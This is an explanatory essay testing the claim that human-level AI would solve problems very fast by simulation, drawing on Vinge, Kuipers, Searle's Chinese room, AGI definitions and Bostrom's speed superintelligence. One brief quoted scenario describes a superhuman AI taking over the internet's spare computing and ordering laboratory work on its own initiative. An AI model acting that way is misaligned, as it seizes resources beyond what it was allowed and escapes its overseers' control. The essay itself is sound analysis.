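# Strong AI and the claim that machines would solve problems very fast by simulation

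## The claim and its premises

Strong AI now usually means a machine that reasons and solves problems as well as a person across most kinds of task. Many who expect such a machine also expect it to solve problems very fast, because it could think and try things out in simulation more quickly than people work or events unfold. Forecasts of sudden upheaval after human-level AI arrives often depend on this second expectation, called the speed claim here.

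An early version of the claim appears in "Why Work Toward the Singularity?", an essay from the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists the essay among Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. The essay says that even people could probably overcome the difficulties in question "given hundreds of years to think about it". The technology writer Kevin Kelly quoted this line in The Technium's *Thinkism* and objected that many problems need experiments as well as thought. The line is about people, and applying it to machines requires the further premise that a machine can do a few centuries' worth of human thinking in an afternoon. If so, a machine could solve in an afternoon any problem that people could solve with a few centuries of thought.

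"Strong AI" also has an older, philosophical sense, John Searle's thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. The speed claim does not depend on that thesis, because a machine that understood nothing in Searle's sense might still solve problems very fast. The claim uses "strong AI" to describe what a machine can do, a sense now usually called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

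Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made simulation central to the claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he compared three ways of finding out what works. Natural selection tests each possibility on living animals, so it can go no faster than they breed and die. People can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the same simulations much faster still, and Vinge expected that step to matter as much as the one from the lower animals to humans. He gave no calculation for the round figure of "thousands of times", but his comparison implies that the speed would come from running more trials in a model and fewer in the world.

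### Model, simulation, imagination, planning

Suppose a couple want to know whether their new sofa will fit round the landing on their stairs. They could carry it up and see, or they could measure the sofa and the landing, draw the landing to scale, cut out a paper sofa at the same scale and slide it round the corner.

The drawing and the cut-out together are a model, a representation that someone can use to work out what would happen if they did something. Sliding the paper sofa along a little at a time to see whether a corner crosses a wall is simulation, which means running the model forward step by step to see what it predicts.

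Someone who has moved a lot of furniture may just picture a sofa going up on end and tilting past the banister. In people, imagination is this picturing of what is not present. AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for simulation inside a model that the system itself has learned, whether or not it involves anything like a picture. Planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. For example, a couple moving a sofa might predict that it will jam if they carry it flat, hit the ceiling if they stand it on end, and get past the banister if they take its legs off, so they decide to remove the legs.

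The whole attraction of using a drawing to plan how to move a sofa is that a mistake on paper is cheaper than repairing plaster. But the drawing can mislead in ways that carrying the sofa cannot. For example, it is flat and doesn't show the ceiling.

### The argument

The speed claim, written out as an argument, has five premises:

1. A machine can reason as well as a person.
2. It can run much faster than a brain.
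3. Solving a problem consists largely of trying out possibilities in a model.
4. The model matches the world closely enough for its answers to hold.
5. The model runs faster than what it represents, and building and checking it does not use up the time saved.

Therefore the machine solves problems very fast.

Vinge's comparison openly relies on the second and third premises and largely assumes the last two, as is common. The first two premises concern the machine, and people have debated them for decades. The other three concern the problem as much as the machine, so they can hold for some problems and not others.

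The speed claim depends on Premise 1 because speed only multiplies the ability a mind already has. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce a single human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is also better in kind. The speed claim requires only weak superhumanity, but that still means starting with human-level ability.

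For premise 2, Benjamin Kuipers, who worked on AI himself, estimated in *What about the Singularity?* (2006) that electronic speeds are six to eight orders of magnitude above the brain's. He supposed that a laboratory finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaves it running until noon on Monday. At the low end of his estimate, a million times the brain's speed, those 72 hours give the machine over 8,200 years of thought. At the same rate, three centuries of thought take a little over two and a half hours, which fits within the afternoon that the Singularity Institute's line needs. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* considers a whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a particular brain in software, that does more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. This is about a billion times as fast as a person, or a thousand times Kuipers's low estimate. The FAQ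 adds that hundreds or millions of copies could work on separate problems at the same time.

These are suppositions about hardware, and the gap between them suggests that little constrains them. Kuipers thought the machine would most likely go mad with boredom before the weekend was over.

The speed claim depends heavily on premise 3. Once the couple have their measurements, solving the sofa problem is mostly a matter of trying possibilities, but somebody has to go upstairs with a tape to get those measurements. Other problems are hard because the solver has to think of a possibility worth trying, or see that the question was the wrong one. A defender of the speed claim can answer that these are also kinds of search, over ideas instead of positions on a landing. Whether that answer is informative or just stretches the word "search" is part of the dispute.

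Premise 4 is that an answer found in the model also works in the real world. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, the computer scientist Michael Littman said that anything short of the real world is an approximation, which is excellent for proposing solutions but not enough to evaluate them. Asked how likely a human-level AI with a fast internet connection was to become superhuman within five years, he said 1%, though he added that five years would at least leave time for some experiments. The question assumed a machine running at human speed, so his answer doesn't address premise 2, but it does show that he expects experiments to determine the pace.

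Someone can reject Littman's view without thinking that models are perfect, because a model only has to be right about the details that affect the answer. The couple's drawing can leave out the colour of the wallpaper, and also the ceiling if the sofa is going round flat. But it is hard to know in advance which details a model can safely leave out.

Premise 5 is about time. Let N be the number of attempts needed to find one that works, w the time an attempt takes in the world, and s the time it takes in the model. Let B be the time to build the model and C the time to check its answer in the world. Trial and error in the world takes N × w, and simulation takes B + N × s + C.

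Without simulation, suppose the couple would need six attempts at five minutes each, or half an hour in all. With simulation, measuring and drawing takes ten minutes, the six attempts on paper take ten seconds each, and carrying the sofa up takes five minutes, for a total of sixteen minutes. If the couple could think a million times faster, the attempts on paper would take almost no time, but the job would still take about fifteen minutes, because nearly all the time is spent on B and C, the measuring and the carrying.

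The same formula also shows when the speed claim should hold. If the landing took 600 attempts, trial and error would take 50 hours, and the fast thinkers would still be done in fifteen minutes, 200 times sooner. Simulation is worthwhile when a problem needs a great many attempts and one model serves for all of them. Robot makers already use this approach in some of their work. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control layer for the company's humanoid robots that learned entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, before it ran on a real machine. As a precaution against the failure of premise 4, Figure's engineers varied the simulated conditions at random so that the controller would not depend on any one version of the physics being right.

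Even enthusiasts' scenarios tend to include a B or a C. In one that Kelly quotes, a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It then emails its orders to a dozen laboratories and waits two days for FedEx deliveries.

### A theorem, a cup of coffee and a drug

Since the last three premises depend on the problem, it helps to have particular problems in view. Three will do, because they put the strain in different places. (Premise 2 is about the machine alone, and no choice of problem tests it.)

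The first example is proving a theorem. A formal proof is a chain of steps from accepted starting points, each following by a stated rule. The model and the thing it represents are the same here, since a proof that is correct on the computer is correct, so premise 4 holds automatically. Premise 5 nearly does too, because a program can check each step mechanically and there is nothing to wait for. Premises 1 and 3 are harder to satisfy. If ten moves are available at every step, there are 10<sup>30</sup> chains of thirty steps, and a machine that tried a billion of them a second would need some 30 trillion years. Running it a million times faster lets it search chains just six steps longer in the same time. Blind trial is therefore impractical, and success depends on a sense of which moves are promising. It is hard to say whether that sense is itself a product of search or is the reasoning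 that premise 1 had to assume from the start.

The coffee problem comes from an interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes a workshop where a participant turned the remark into a "Wozniak Test" for machines with bodies. The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home and has to ring or knock before it can reach the kitchen. Wozniak thought it would have to learn as people do, by taking wrong turnings and going back. A critic writing for Charcoal Design replied that he had confused learning with problem-solving, since anyone can find the kitchen in a friend's new house in seconds. People can do this because they arrive with a good general model of kitchens (cups live in cupboards, the kettle is near a socket) and fill in the rest by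 looking. The robot needs that model too, and it needs to correct it on the spot, which challenges premise 4.

Making coffee is easier than making it in a strange house. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that prepares cups in a busy kitchen. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. The same company's later system comes closer. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, reports that the system can work an espresso machine, a task in its training data, and that in a separate test it followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens it had never seen. The system also has some imagination in the AI researchers' sense, because it uses a world model. This is a model, usually learned from data, of how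 an environment changes and how actions affect it. The world model generates images of how the scene should look shortly, and the robot acts to bring that about.

Figure tested its own newer system, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that the robot completed the whole task 56% of the time, against 8% for an otherwise identical system without prior training on a huge collection of recorded human activity. The tasks were tidying living rooms, making beds and folding towels, and did not include making coffee. The 56% also measures how well practised skills carry over to a new house, which is only part of what premise 4 requires.

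The post *Someone on reddit said, “Remember robots still can’t go into a new house…”* proposes a test that needs no robot, in which a person walks through a house, sends photographs to a language model, and does whatever it says until there is coffee. This would test the reasoning by itself. Premise 5 would still apply a little, because a kettle takes about three minutes to boil, which is nearly six years of waiting at Kuipers's rate.

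Finding a drug that works is a hard case for both premise 4 and premise 5. The substance has to reach the right tissue, act on the disease there and do no worse harm elsewhere, in bodies that differ in ways no one has fully described. A model of how one molecule fits against another covers a small part of this. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over five years, a direct test takes five years, so C in the formula is five years however quickly the machine found the molecule. Avoiding the trial would require a model of the human body so reliable that doctors would accept its predictions instead, and showing that it is that reliable would require comparing many of its predictions with what happened to actual patients.

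## Two meanings of strong AI

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" as the name of a thesis about minds that he wanted to refute. By 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using the term for a machine at least as capable as a person. Both meanings are still in use, so a claim that strong AI is impossible may not conflict with a claim that it is ten years away.

### The Chinese room

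*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes "weak" AI from strong AI. Weak AI, to which Searle had no objection, holds that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because a psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to make it precise and can then test it. Strong AI holds that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program explains how people understand.

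His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could also answer questions of this kind because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

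To test this, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols by their shapes, so he can follow them without knowing what the symbols mean. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand the story or the questions.

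The computer has nothing that he lacks. So if he can run the program without understanding Chinese, running the program cannot be enough for understanding Chinese. A decade later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument from three premises, which he called axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols, whatever the symbols mean.
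2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.

It follows that no program is enough by itself to make a mind. The room is meant to support the third premise, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than many people assume. He thought that machines can think, since he took people to be biological machines, and he left open whether something made of silicon could. He claimed that a thinking machine would need physical powers equivalent to those by which brains produce minds, and that it could not get them just by running a program.

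### The whole room, and a robot

Many of Searle's critics give the "systems reply", which holds that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the man, and he would still not understand Chinese.

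The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block thought such a man would be more like two people in one head. Cole suggested asking the system in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese would not be evidence about whether whoever they did describe understood it.

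Searle had already considered a version of this. He objected that the supposed Chinese speaker in his head knows only which squiggle follows which, and that the only reason to credit it with understanding is the quality of its answers. The two sides disagree about whether good answers are evidence of understanding, so neither makes much progress. The memorising man shows that a program could run in someone's head without that person understanding its output, but it does not show that no understanding is there.

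Other critics agreed that a computer shut in a room would not know what a hamburger is. In their "robot reply", they proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for hamburgers would have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols. He added that these critics had given up strong AI as he had defined it, because they made understanding depend on something besides the program.

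He seems right about that, but a critic can accept it and still think the robot understands. In his 1990 article, Searle himself gave a reason to want a connection with the world. In his room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while an onlooker could treat them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the shuffling favours one reading over another, but a link to a camera pointed at a hamburger would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that a program alone is not enough but thought Searle was wrong about robots. Fodor argued that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and a thing, but that this doesn't make every link wrong.

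By Searle's reasoning, a robot could make good coffee in every unfamiliar kitchen it entered without understanding anything about coffee.

### A simulated storm and a simulated proof

Searle thought people believed a program could be a mind because they confused simulation with duplication. Nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench people or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and he thought it just as odd to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. In the 1990 article he added that nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates a stomach.

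Simulated rain doesn't wet anyone because wetness requires water, but a proof is the same proof in ink, in chalk or in a computer's memory. If a program simulates a mathematician who writes down a correct proof, then the program has produced a correct proof. Arithmetic is similar. Searle's desk adding machine, as he pointed out, can calculate but understands nothing, and its totals are still right.

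Some translations are usable even if no thinking went into producing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Dneprov's hero concludes, much as Searle does, that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, but a Russian speaker could still read the translated sentence.

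Defenders of strong AI in Searle's sense think that understanding consists in a certain kind of processing, so anything that copies the processing also has the understanding. Searle thought that understanding is a biological product, like milk. The rainstorm example illustrates his view but doesn't support it, because one must already agree that understanding is like rain rather than like a translation.

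The speed claim depends on the distinction between simulating and duplicating, whatever the answer to that question. A proof found inside a computer is a finished solution. If the problem is to make coffee or cure patients, a simulation can supply only a forecast or a plan, which may still be useful. Someone or something must then boil the water or dose the patients, and that takes time however fast the simulation runs.

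### Understanding, ability and speed

Searle's argument puts no limit on what machines can do. It assumes that the answers coming out of the room are as good as a native speaker's, and Searle wrote that a system could have human capacities in some field without any intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way thoughts are about things. Dennett (1987) reports in *Fast Thinking* that Searle often granted that, for all he knew, a device made of silicon chips could match a brain's behaviour in real time. So even if Searle was right about everything, a machine that understands nothing might still prove a theorem quickly, and if he was wrong, it would not follow that a machine with a mind would be fast.

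Searle's Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus had raised an objection about what AI programs are able to do. As *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) summarises it, Dreyfus thought the programs lacked the vast store of unspoken background knowledge that people have, and the common sense to draw on the right part of it as circumstances change. Engineers can test this objection, and if it is true, it counts against the first premise of the speed claim, that a machine can reason as well as a person. The Chinese room does not support it, or the broader claim that a machine without understanding will eventually make mistakes, because the program in the room never makes any.

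Speed does matter in one family of replies to Searle. A man with a rule book is extremely slow. Dennett cites a calculation by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At one operation a second, a man would need about 32 million years to do what the brain does in one second. Perhaps people deny that the room understands only because they imagine it running at the wrong speed.

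Churchland and Churchland made the point with an analogy to light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a sceptic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the sceptic concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The sceptic is wrong because the magnet is moving about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly to produce visible light. By coincidence, the man doing one operation a second is slower than the brain by the same factor, on Sejnowski's estimate.

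The story is a good warning against trusting intuitions about slow devices, but a much weaker argument that speed can turn symbol-shuffling into thought. The slow magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, and Maxwell's best answer is that the room is already full of light too feeble for eyes to detect. If the cases are parallel, the slow Chinese room already understands and nobody can tell. Running it faster would change what observers notice but not what the room understands.

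The Churchlands did not believe the room understands. They thought rule-following programs were the wrong design and had more hope for networks modelled on the brain, but they accused Searle of assuming his third premise instead of proving it. Searle replied that the comparison with light fails, because physics explains how electromagnetic waves cause the effects of light, whereas symbols as such can only cause the program's next step. A running computer has many other physical effects, but Searle thought a defender of strong AI could not appeal to them after claiming that only the program matters.

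Dennett thought speed was "of the essence" for a different reason: a creature that cannot work out what is changing around it in time to respond is not practically intelligent, however complex it may be. Only speed relative to the environment matters. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could also be a hundred times slower and lose nothing. Dennett compared two machines that run the same program, one of them about a million times slower and made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the real world, so he thought we might call that one a mind and not the other.

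Suppose both machines prove the same theorem. The fast one takes an hour and the beer cans take 114 years, but the two proofs are identical line by line. It is hard to see how the first proof could be evidence of a mind if the second is not. The philosopher Tim Maudlin came to a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking. The article adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than people would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

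If both machines try to make coffee, a decision that takes the fast one a second takes the slow one eleven and a half days, and the kettle boils dry in the meantime. Dennett was right that speed is part of ability when a task has to keep up with events. His argument doesn't settle Searle's question about understanding. It also addresses only the disadvantage of being slower than events, with little on the benefits of being far faster than them, which Nick Bostrom calls speed superintelligence.

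Dennett offered to bet a considerable sum that only an organic brain could control, in real time, behaviour as clever as that of the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO. He thought computers might have the right program but be unable to run it fast enough. He considered this speculative, but it shows that someone can accept strong AI in Searle's sense and still doubt that machines will think quickly.

### From minds to abilities

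The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came from people interested in what machines could do. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition includes speed but leaves out consciousness and understanding in Searle's sense. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google, Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase in 2001, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

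Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) helped to attach Searle's label "strong AI" to a different idea, machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Kurzweil knew Searle's argument well and rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese". Anyone who believes that has little reason to separate the two senses of "strong AI", because a machine with human-level abilities would necessarily have a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the room as an intended counterexample to this sort of view, on which acting intelligently is all that intelligence requires.

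Also in 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. The test assesses how well machines do these jobs rather than whether they have minds.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly set consciousness aside. For the purposes of his argument, he measured intelligence wholly by behaviour, so that Searle's objection could not arise. He defined three grades of AI. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

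Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had tried in 2007 to define intelligence without mentioning people. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure covers every environment that a computer program could generate. In each one the agent acts, receives observations and earns rewards, and its score is its expected total reward. The measure adds up these scores but gives more weight to simple environments. Each extra bit in the shortest program that generates an environment halves that environment's weight.

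In this scheme the agent and the environment take turns. The environment does not change while the agent thinks, so being slow does not lower the agent's score. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score, although no real computer could run it. Intelligence defined this way is very different from the kind in Dennett's kitchen example.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places this theoretical ideal at the far end of a continuum. Human-level AGI comes much earlier, with "artificial superintelligence" in between. The report informally describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework gives a more definite threshold for AGI. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on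 a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The older sense is still in use, and some current writing switches between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Chinese room opens with computers that play chess, write essays and pass professional exams. It raises the question of whether further development will produce computers that fully match or exceed human intelligence, and presents Alan Turing as answering yes and Searle's argument as the case for no. But computers could match people at every task on that list without contradicting Searle's conclusion. The article also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's opinion that self-driving cars have refuted the Chinese room. A car that gets through traffic is good evidence of ability, but Searle had already said that a robot could have the ability without any understanding.

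### Two awkward machines

Definitions are easiest to compare on cases their authors were not thinking about. One such case is a machine that proves famous theorems and does other desk work well but cannot make a cup of coffee. Another is a machine that reasons as well as anyone but takes a year to produce each sentence.

| Definition | Proves theorems, cannot make coffee | Takes a year per sentence |
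|---|---|---|
| Gubrud's AGI | Fails, because industry needs some physical work | Fails, because it does not rival the brain in speed |
| Nilsson's employment test | Scores the share of jobs that it can do | Scores close to zero |
| Chalmers's "AI" | Unclear, since it depends on how much coffee-making counts | Unclear, since he set no pace |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Could score very high | Loses nothing for being slow |
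| "Competent" AGI | Can pass, because physical tasks do not count | Depends on whether the tests have time limits |

A machine that can't make coffee may or may not have a problem with reasoning. A paralysed person can talk a visitor through an unfamiliar kitchen, and nobody would say that this person reasons below human level. The same is true of a machine that lacks only hands, as long as it can direct a visitor just as well. If it sends the visitor to look for the kettle in the bathroom, it does have a problem with reasoning, even if it can prove theorems. Human-level ability at making coffee also requires the physical skill to grip and move objects.

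The slow machine is a bigger problem for the speed claim. It takes a year, or about 31.6 million seconds, to produce a sentence, so running it a million times faster would produce one every 32 seconds, which is slower than ordinary conversation. Benjamin Kuipers estimated what a machine could think through in a weekend by multiplying a human pace by a million. A machine that reaches human level on a definition that ignores time may not have a human pace to multiply. It would then need most or all of its hardware's speed just to reach one.

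This had already happened by 1990, when Churchland and Churchland noted that signals travelled about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet realistic simulations of how people recognise objects took far longer than people do. The computers performed each step quickly, but there were too many steps and they performed them mostly one at a time, while the brain performs millions at once. Computers have improved enormously since then, but the example still shows that faster signals do not guarantee faster thinking.

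### Which humans, and at what?

Critics of the phrase "human level" object that it has no fixed meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several definitions in current use. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another, common in surveys of experts, requires it to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A third divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests to measure each. Some forecasters look at a machine's effect on the economy instead of its abilities. A system could meet one of these standards years before it met another.

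Many useful words are vague, and a machine far above or below every proposed threshold for strong AI is easy to classify. This usual defence of the term is true but doesn't help much with machines near the thresholds. A better answer is to set the standard according to the problem. The Singularity Institute's remark was about what people could do with hundreds of years to think. For a hard theorem, those people would be mathematicians, who pass their results on to students who improve on them. Like Vernor Vinge's very fast dog, a machine that reasoned like the median adult could run for just as long without making progress.

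Median human ability is therefore too low a standard for proving theorems, but it is about right for making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which most adults can do. Finding a drug takes chemists, doctors and statisticians, so a machine that did the whole job would have to match specialists in several fields.

Another problem is that a machine's abilities are uneven. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AI models had a "jagged" profile across a framework's ten cognitive domains. They excelled at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge but did poorly at storing long-term memories and at speed. Overall, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Later models have overtaken both, but a single score still doesn't show where a model is weak. If the ten domains count equally, a machine that is perfect in five and scores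 zero in the other five gets 50%, and so does a machine that scores 50% in every domain. Only the first can do anything perfectly, and neither can do a job that requires full marks in all ten.

People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be a bad cook and still have human-level intelligence. People also work in teams to cover one another's weaknesses, and machines can do the same. But if a person has to cover for the machine, that part of the work goes at a human pace. Suppose a project takes ten months and one month of it still needs a human. However fast the machine is, the project takes at least a month, so it can go at most ten times as fast. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect that any cognitive tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, with growing pressure to automate them.

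Unevenness can also favour the speed claim, because by the time a machine's weakest ability reaches human level, its strongest ones may be far above it. The first machine to satisfy the strictest definitions of AGI could therefore already be superhuman at most things.

Systems in late 2026 are like this. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI had done by then. It had constructed a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It had translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It had also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted fixes for them. The median adult could do none of these things, and few experts could do more than one.

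The same report does not cover progress in general robotics, where the record is much weaker. Figure's humanoid robot often failed at chores in unfamiliar homes, whereas an ordinary adult would almost never fail to make a bed or fold a towel. Genewein and colleagues still describe human-level AGI as a future development, perhaps within a decade or less, and they think many cognitive tasks may continue to require people.

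The first premise of the speed claim therefore already holds for a good deal of mathematics, but not yet for making coffee in a stranger's house. Drug research is a mixed case because AI agents can do some, but not all, of a research team's work. They now propose new uses for existing medicines and hold tournaments to decide which hypotheses are most promising.

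## What running a mind faster would change

A machine that reasons as well as a person might still take as long, so the speed claim depends on a second premise, that the machine would take far less time. The usual argument for this premise compares the speeds of computer chips and neurons. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip switches billions of times a second. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, puts the ratio at ten million. If a chip could do in one tick what the whole brain does in the time a neuron takes to fire, a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person.

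### Fast parts, slow thoughts

A single chip can't do that, because so many of a brain's slow parts work at once. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated their combined work at roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second by multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10<sup>14</sup> by estimating the computing needed to do part of the retina's job and scaling that up to the whole brain. Bostrom treated his own figure as close to an upper limit, since many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work.

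A single processor that performs a billion operations a second, one after another, would need 28 hours to do what a brain does in a second, by Moravec's estimate, and a little over three years by Bostrom's. Although its parts are ten million times as fast as neurons, it would run a mind at least a hundred thousand times more slowly than a brain does.

The remedy is to use more processors. The largest supercomputers passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 2022. One of these machines could run a brain at 10 times human speed on Bostrom's figure, or 10,000 times on Moravec's, if the brain's work divided perfectly among the machine's processors. Running it at a million times human speed would take between 100 and 100,000 such supercomputers. A mind designed differently from a brain might need far fewer operations, or more. Either way, the speed of a machine's thought depends on how many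 operations the thought takes and how much computing its owner can pay for, neither of which is determined by how fast a chip switches.

Extra processors can speed up a single mind only until every piece of work that can be done at the same time has its own processor. After that, the limit is set by the steps that must happen one after another. A brain can fit only about 100 such steps into a second of thought, because its neurons signal about 100 times a second, and this small number supports the speed claim. For a chip with a billion ticks a second, the limit would be ten million times human speed if each step took one tick, or 10,000 times if each took a thousand, perhaps because results have to travel between processors.

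### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

A computer that can run one mind at 10,000 times human speed could instead run 10,000 minds at human speed. The amount of thinking is the same, but the results can be very different.

Suppose a theorem would take a mathematician a year to prove, with nine months spent on smaller results that different people could prove separately and three months on steps that each build on the last. One mind running at 10,000 times human speed would finish in 53 minutes, while ten thousand minds at human speed would need more than three months, because they could only divide up the smaller results. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he noted that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. He thought it equally true that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

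Members of a group also spend time telling one another what they have found. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything. The post considers the objection that people in a group bring different knowledge and approaches, and answers that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This is true in principle, but someone stuck on a bad idea doesn't always get past it by spending more time alone with it.

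Machines would at least be easier to organise than people. Genewein and colleagues point out that anyone who can copy a program can also copy its memory. Ten thousand copies could therefore all start work knowing everything the original had learned, which no laboratory could achieve by hiring people. But identical copies are likely to get stuck on the same bad idea.

More minds may not produce many more discoveries. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted important advances in science and technology using four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read most of what others produce. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries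 go first, and that each of their own experiments had been much harder than the one before.

These explanations have different consequences for machines. If the problem is organisation, a million copies might add little, but one very fast mind would avoid the problem because it would have no colleagues to keep up with. If the problem is that discoveries get harder, the fast mind would run into it too, and sooner. The count is weak evidence for either explanation, because people who list important advances tend to choose a few from each period, however much science was done in it.

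### A thesis in an afternoon

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. He distinguishes it from a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. His simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Milan's blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage of Bostrom's 2014 book that gives the figures.

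Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would need only seconds to read a book and an afternoon to write a PhD thesis. A book that takes a person ten hours would take the emulation 3.6 seconds, so the first figure is right. A four-hour afternoon would give the emulation 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years with no breaks for sleep. That is about as long as a PhD takes, but much more time than a student spends working. The work a student does in four years of 40-hour weeks would take the emulation about 50 minutes without stopping.

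In Bostrom's example, an emulation running at a million times human speed would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed equals eight million hours of human time, or about 913 years. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take 4,000 years to do that much work, so Bostrom's figure of a millennium is also on the cautious side.

Both figures are for work that consists entirely of thinking. They suit a thesis in logic better than one in chemistry, where thinking faster would not speed up the reactions.

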